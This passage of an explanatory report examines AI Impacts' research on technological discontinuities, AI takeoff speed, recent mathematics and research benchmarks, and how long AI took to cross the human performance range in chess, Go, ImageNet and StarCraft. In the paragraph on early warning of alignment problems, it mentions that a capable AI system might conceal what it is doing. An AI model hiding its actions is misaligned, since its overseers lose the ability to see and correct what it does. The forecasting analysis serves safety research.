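Flight may be an exception. A commenter pointed out that experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the Wright brothers flew, and Korzekwa agreed that people then may have been confused about the whole problem. He said he couldn't tell how much to conclude from his examples, because uncertainty is hard to define and to judge in retrospect. The examples also leave out failed projects. Experts disagree about many ideas that never work, so disagreement alone is not a sign that a breakthrough is close.

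### From the patterns to takeoff

Korzekwa thought AI was unlikely to conform fully to the usual pattern, but he wanted a typical case as a starting point. If AI did follow the pattern, the first system with an important new ability would be poor in most respects. People would probably see the ability before it could do much harm, but the system would improve quickly, so they might have little time to respond. Experts would probably have disagreed about whether the ability was possible until someone demonstrated it, so many people might not have prepared for it.

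The light-intensity figures illustrate how much the second step matters. Suppose the first system needs a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings, before it becomes dangerous. That would take about 66 years at the average pace before 1945, but a little over three at the pace that followed the laser. The patterns therefore suggest a takeoff that comes with some warning but doesn't give people decades to keep correcting their mistakes.

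In April 2022 Korzekwa argued that a slow takeoff would give early warning of alignment problems, which are failures to make AI pursue what its developers intend. Such warnings would help most if weak systems failed in the same ways as strong ones. His later paper on product safety gives a reason to doubt this, since it warns that a capable system might conceal what it is doing.

All of this assumes that AI is a typical technology. Korzekwa wrote that he had views on how AI was likely to differ from past technologies but did not want to go into them in the post, so the post is not his forecast of takeoff.

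### The dispute over nuclear weapons

Korzekwa allowed that a first version might be dangerous under the right conditions, such as a multibillion-dollar effort by a state. His clearest historical exception was the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly and in secret, and its materials were extremely scarce. He argued that these constraints led its scientists to solve many practical problems before testing the basic principle. Otherwise they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

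A critic whose account now appears only as "anonymous" disputed this in the comments on the copy AI Impacts posted to LessWrong. The same critic also told Korzekwa to learn no lessons from history. They argued that getting enough uranium or plutonium was the hardest part, that physics largely fixed the design because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and that nobody would have wanted a smaller test bomb.

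Korzekwa answered that he meant a larger and heavier device, not a weaker one. A gun-type plutonium bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, would have been too long to fit in an aircraft. This was partly why the project developed a different design. He agreed that scarcity alone might have ruled out the usual trial and error, but thought it was a mistake to attribute the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to physics.

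The critic replied that Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, already was the crude prototype. It was an inefficient gun-type device with hardly any moving parts, yet it far outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this "a fair point", but noted that Little Boy used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, a strong reason not to experiment freely. He thought the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great as that of nuclear weapons over conventional explosives, and that the first useful laser was about as simple as Little Boy. The first laser was still not very useful, because attempts were cheap and nobody needed it to be useful the first time.

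The comparison shows that a large physical advantage does not guarantee a useful first device, but it is weaker evidence that cost and secrecy explain why the first bombs were useful. A bomb needs little more than energy to be destructive, and even one too heavy for an aircraft might have destroyed a harbour. Physics probably explains more of this case than Korzekwa allowed, though the wartime constraints help explain why aircraft could carry the first bombs.

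Korzekwa concluded that nuclear weapons belong in the relevant reference class, and that their history should make people more worried about artificial general intelligence. Both explanations support this worry. If physics was the cause, AI might also have a threshold beyond which even a crude system is extremely powerful. If cost and secrecy were the cause, an expensive, secret AI project might skip the harmless early versions.

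The critic objected more broadly that anyone can find a pattern by choosing the technology, the metric and the period, and that even an abrupt AI takeoff would look smooth at a fine enough scale. The critic argued that it would be better to study the underlying science. Early in the twentieth century, forecasters could have estimated how powerful nuclear weapons could be from the masses of uranium and its fission products, but not from the trend in conventional explosives. That is a good argument for using physical knowledge where it exists. For AI, the critic suggested the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. That limit constrains how much energy computing needs, but forecasters can't use it to determine how quickly AI will become more capable.

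### AI without a clear first version

Another commenter pointed out that computers, guns and mobile phones had not arrived in sudden steps, and that AI might not either. Korzekwa thought this was "basically right". He said that his examples relied heavily on distinct events, and that there might be no clear first version of an AI that transforms the world. He added that some of the examples, including penicillin, had not been discontinuities by the team's measure. The patterns can therefore apply without a jump in a metric, but only if people can recognise when the invention arrives. If they can't, no single demonstration would settle the experts' argument or alert everyone else.

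The same commenter suggested that AI might be more like large ships and buildings, with most progress coming from bigger versions of existing systems. Korzekwa said this "doesn't seem crazy". Building heights had followed the underlying technology very poorly, and if AI did the same, its first dangerous system might not fit his patterns. He guessed that AI would not do the same, because the worrying abilities are much more valuable than height. But penicillin was also valuable, and its development was still delayed by a decade.

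A few months before Korzekwa published the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated a closely related question. Both expected very fast progress once AI was superhuman, but they disagreed about what would happen before then. Christiano expected merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. He thought a method that improves faster than its rivals usually starts out worse and overtakes them later, which is close to Korzekwa's first two patterns. Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a threshold after which its ability to improve itself would abruptly change the rate of progress. Evolution offers some support for this view, since fairly small differences between human and chimpanzee brains led to enormous differences in ability.

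Korzekwa's patterns favour Christiano's view that crude forerunners are likely, but they are less reassuring about how useful forerunners would be as a warning. One objection to Christiano was that people invest little in a new method while it is worse than the old one, which leaves more room for sudden improvement when they switch. Knowing about the poor early cars might not have saved someone who had invested in horses. Christiano replied that cars had replaced horses slowly, with many bad cars before the good ones. Rapid improvement after a first version fits either account, so the patterns don't settle the disagreement.

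### The patterns in recent AI

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, offers a rough test of the first two patterns. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers who spent weeks turning their own research into questions whose answers could be checked automatically. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI had suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

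The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems, removed 7, and left 31 unchanged. These changes can't explain most of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems in the tier, so early models had solved at most about 10 percent of the unchanged problems.

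This looks like a poor beginning followed by rapid improvement, but a low starting score was likely because the test's problems were meant to be extremely hard for the AI of the time. Tier 4 also has no scores from before July 2025, so it can show that progress was fast but not that it had sped up.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. AI had already settled other open problems by then, including the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The low scores therefore reflect the choice of problems and the budget, and don't show when an ability first appeared.

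A separate trial gives better evidence about practical usefulness. First Proof (2026) set AI systems ten research mathematics problems in October 2026 and had thirty experts grade the answers. ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. Each solved two more than in the previous round, and both entries cost less. But the reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and found the systems' explanations generally weak. This fits Korzekwa's idea that a new technology tends to do well first on the qualities its builders pursue hardest.

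GPT-6 Astra fits the patterns badly on measures of general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it 61 points on a broad index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was a small step beyond models already in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as a product for everyday professional work. It was neither a nearly useless first version nor the start of an obvious acceleration in general ability, and someone waiting for a crude first system as a warning would have had trouble deciding which model that was.

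## How long AI takes to pass through the human range

A forecaster who can't tell which AI system counts as a first version can still compare AI systems with people. AI Impacts studied how many years AI takes to go from matching a human beginner at a task to matching the best people. It calls the span between these two levels the human performance range.

How long AI takes to cross the human range affects how much warning society would get. If AI takes thirty years to go from beginner to expert at writing malicious software, people will see mediocre AI-written malware for decades and can prepare for better. If it takes three months, they may barely notice the mediocre malware before expert malware appears. One argument for a fast takeoff is that human minds are nearly alike compared with the range of possible minds, so AI that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top.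 If AI took a long time to cross the range on many tasks, that would count against the argument.

For each task, the researchers chose a way to compare performance, defined a beginner level and a top human level, and looked up when AI first reached each. The time between the two dates is how long AI took to pass through the human range.

### Three years in image recognition

Korzekwa found that AI crossed the human range fastest in ImageNet, the image-labelling contest that AlexNet won in 2012. A contestant gets five guesses at what an image shows and scores if any of them is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its beginner level from five volunteers, who were people at AI Impacts and a few friends. They got between 74 and 89 percent of the images right, with a median of 81 percent (a 19 percent error rate). They had no time limit,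 so their scores partly reflect how patient they were.

Korzekwa set the top of the human range using the better of two annotators from an earlier study, who had practised on a few hundred images and learned many of the categories. That annotator got 5.1 percent of 1,500 images wrong. AlexNet beat the volunteers in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent (the group's study of discontinuities used 16.4 percent). In 2015 a neural network called ResNet reached 4.5 percent, slightly better than the annotator, so AI took three years to cross the human range. It had taken at least 14 years to reach the beginner level, counting from LeNet, a pioneering image-recognition network of 1998.

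Five volunteers is a tiny sample, but choosing a different one as the beginner would not change the result much. The least accurate volunteer had an error rate of 26 percent, which the contest's 2011 winner matched, according to figures in Ellis, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that Korzekwa helped mentor. Using that volunteer would lengthen the crossing to about four years, and using the most accurate, who got 11 percent wrong, would shorten it.

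The top level is based on one person, who had an error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 images. The standard error of that rate is about half a percentage point, nearly as large as ResNet's lead. The date is probably still right, because Microsoft achieved 3.6 percent in December 2015.

A bigger problem is that few people label ImageNet pictures for fun, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice. Ellis treated a 5.1 percent error rate as the human average, and set the beginner level at about twice that rate and the superhuman level at half of it. AI reached the beginner level in 2013 and the superhuman level in 2017, so Ellis estimated that it took four years to cross the human range.

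### Decades in games

Chess has a much more demanding top level, because many people devote their lives to it. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to cross the range. The crossing starts in 1957, when a program seems to have had an Elo rating of about 800, roughly that of a human beginner. That rating comes from a graph whose sources Grace could not find. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human had achieved by 2020. Grace did not use Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov as the endpoint, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. Using that date would still give a crossing of 40 years.

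AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 out of 100 games. Grace reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half of its games against him.

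The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), also by Grace, starts the crossing in about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television. IBM's share price reportedly rose after the company showed the program to shareholders, which is part of the evidence that it played reasonably well. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook was close to the best human player but had not been shown to be better.

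Korzekwa (2020) estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to strong professional level at StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight battles in real time. People who write StarCraft programs told him privately that a program could probably have beaten a new player when the game was released in 1998. The estimate ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The top of the range is therefore a strong professional, not the best player. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end dates come from different games.

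The only medical case concerns diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the back of the eye. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. But the dates Johnson gives, 1996 for the first automatic system and late 2016 for a Google algorithm that matched eight eye specialists, are about 20 years apart.

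The 1996 system was already close to the top of the human range. It caught 88.4 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the average specialist, but correctly cleared only 83.5 percent of healthy patients, compared with the specialist's 95 percent. This case suggests that the last step to expert level can take two decades, but it doesn't show how long AI takes to get there from beginner level. The end date may not hold for other patients. In a comparison described in Retinal Physician, seven algorithms caught between 51 and 86 percent of cases in images from 23,724 American veterans, and most did no better than human graders.

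| Task | Primary author | AI at beginner level | AI at top human level | Length of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Korzekwa | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| StarCraft | Korzekwa | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | About 21 years |
| English draughts | Grace | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 |
| Chess | Grace | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Grace | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
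| Diabetic retinopathy | Johnson | Unknown; just below expert in 1996 | 2016 | "Around ten years", though the dates give 20 |

Most of the start dates are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the board-game crossings short. The evidence is limited to six tasks, four of which are games. Ellis found a similarly slow crossing in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. AI took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. Ellis could not determine when AI reached beginner level because researchers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs.

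### Did AlphaStar win by being faster?

AlphaStar won all five games against MaNa in December 2018. DeepMind had limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, but many observers complained that it still controlled its army with a speed and precision no human could match. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, investigated this complaint using recordings of the games.

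Players usually measure speed in actions per minute, and AlphaStar looked slow by that measure. In the second game it averaged 180 to MaNa's 270, and its peak rate over five seconds was 495 to MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by rapidly switching between his workers and his main building, which probably achieved little. When Korzekwa added pointless actions like these to one of his own games, he averaged 130 actions per minute, up from 50 in an earlier game, and did about as well.

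AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, where it moved units into position, picked off the most vulnerable enemies and used special abilities at precise moments. To find out how fast people can act in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 recorded games between professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. He wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without repeated clicks or orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar's bursts reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy.

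AlphaStar also had an advantage over human players, who see one part of the map at a time and have to move the game's "camera" to look elsewhere. It received information about the whole map at once, except what the game hides from every player, and gave commands directly, without a mouse. This saved it actions and made it easier to fight in several places.

For an exhibition match in January 2019, DeepMind trained a version that had to control a camera. MaNa beat it by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units. Korzekwa suspected that it lost mainly because of the camera and its training, which was half as much as that of the versions that had beaten MaNa. But he could not rule out that the earlier versions had similar flaws and that MaNa had needed a few games to find one.

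Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, although this was harder to establish than many critics assumed. He relied on Reddit users to suggest fast players and, though not an expert on the game, judged for himself which actions were part of combat. His software also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds. These problems make the exact numbers doubtful, but they would have to be severe to explain the whole gap between AlphaStar and the professionals.

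He did not expect such comparisons to get easier. Even though the recordings contained every command from both sides, he struggled to separate careful actions from unnecessary ones. Driving has no simple way to win or lose, and novels have no clear measure of quality. He suggested that researchers might learn more from the broad course of AI progress than from direct comparisons with people.

DeepMind then ran a fairer test. It made AlphaStar use the camera, limited its speed and entered it anonymously in the game's European rankings. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar finished in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. This moves the date for strong professional play from 2018 to 2019 at most, which hardly matters when the crossing took two decades. But AlphaStar did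 not beat the world's best player, so if that is the top level, AI had not completed the crossing by October 2019.

Korzekwa wanted to know when AI would make better decisions than people, so he had good reason to discount AlphaStar's speed. Speed matters more to someone worried about takeoff, because an AI might outcompete people by acting faster, even without making better decisions.

### How wide is the human range?

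The long time AI took to cross the human range in games could mean that human ability varies widely or that AI progress was slow. Korzekwa pointed out in October 2022 that chess ratings may exaggerate how wide the range is. A 400-point Elo gap means ten-to-one odds that the stronger player wins. The gap of 2,082 points between a beginner at 800 and the human record of 2,882 therefore implies odds of about 160,000 to one (10^(2082/400)). But a game lasts dozens of moves and one bad mistake can lose it, so a moderate difference in how often players make mistakes can produce very lopsided results.

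If the gap in underlying skill between the two levels is smaller than the ratings imply, AI took 49 years to make a fairly modest improvement. On other tasks, AI could make a similar improvement quickly if progress were faster.

The range also combines talent with practice. A Go beginner and a champion differ partly because the champion has trained for many years. If researchers compared only people with similar training, the range would be narrower and AI would cross it in less time. The argument that human minds are nearly alike concerns this narrower range. The wider range is probably more useful for warning society, since people are likely to notice AI when it can do what an ordinary person can.

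### Recent crossings

AI now seems to be moving through at least part of the human range much faster than it did in games, though the best recent evidence does not cover the full range from beginner to expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. A separate AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments, so programming ability would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

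They scored each model by how efficiently it used the computing time. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 hours scores 2. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and its GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 0.28. By October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 2.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

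Jaffe and Sherburn did not test human beginners, so nobody can say when AI reached beginner level. If a beginner would need ten times as much computing as the best expert, closing that gap would take about 3.3 doublings, which is ten months at the recent pace but almost four years at the earlier one.

The speed-up also depends on what the researchers measured. When they compared only the quality of the final results, the score had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Opus 5.5's final results were only 14 percent better than the experts' by this measure. Both findings can be true because gains on a research problem often slow down as the easy improvements run out, so a model that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final result much earlier.

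The comparison with people is unusually careful, and some of its choices favour the humans. The researchers used the best human attempt on each problem but averaged each model's attempts, and they spent about $282 on an attempt by Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Other choices favour the AI, such as using problems with quick, reliable scoring, which much real research lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, two models' scores fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. TasteVal also doesn't test the ability to choose which problems are worth studying.

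That choice still seems difficult for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for random guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

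Looking only at completed crossings also makes recent ones seem shorter than they are. If AI reached beginner level at a task in 2020 and has already matched the experts, the crossing took at most six years. A crossing that began that year and will take thirty is not yet in the data. TasteVal partly avoids this problem because it found a change of pace within a single set of tasks, but those tasks cover only choosing experiments, which is one part of research.
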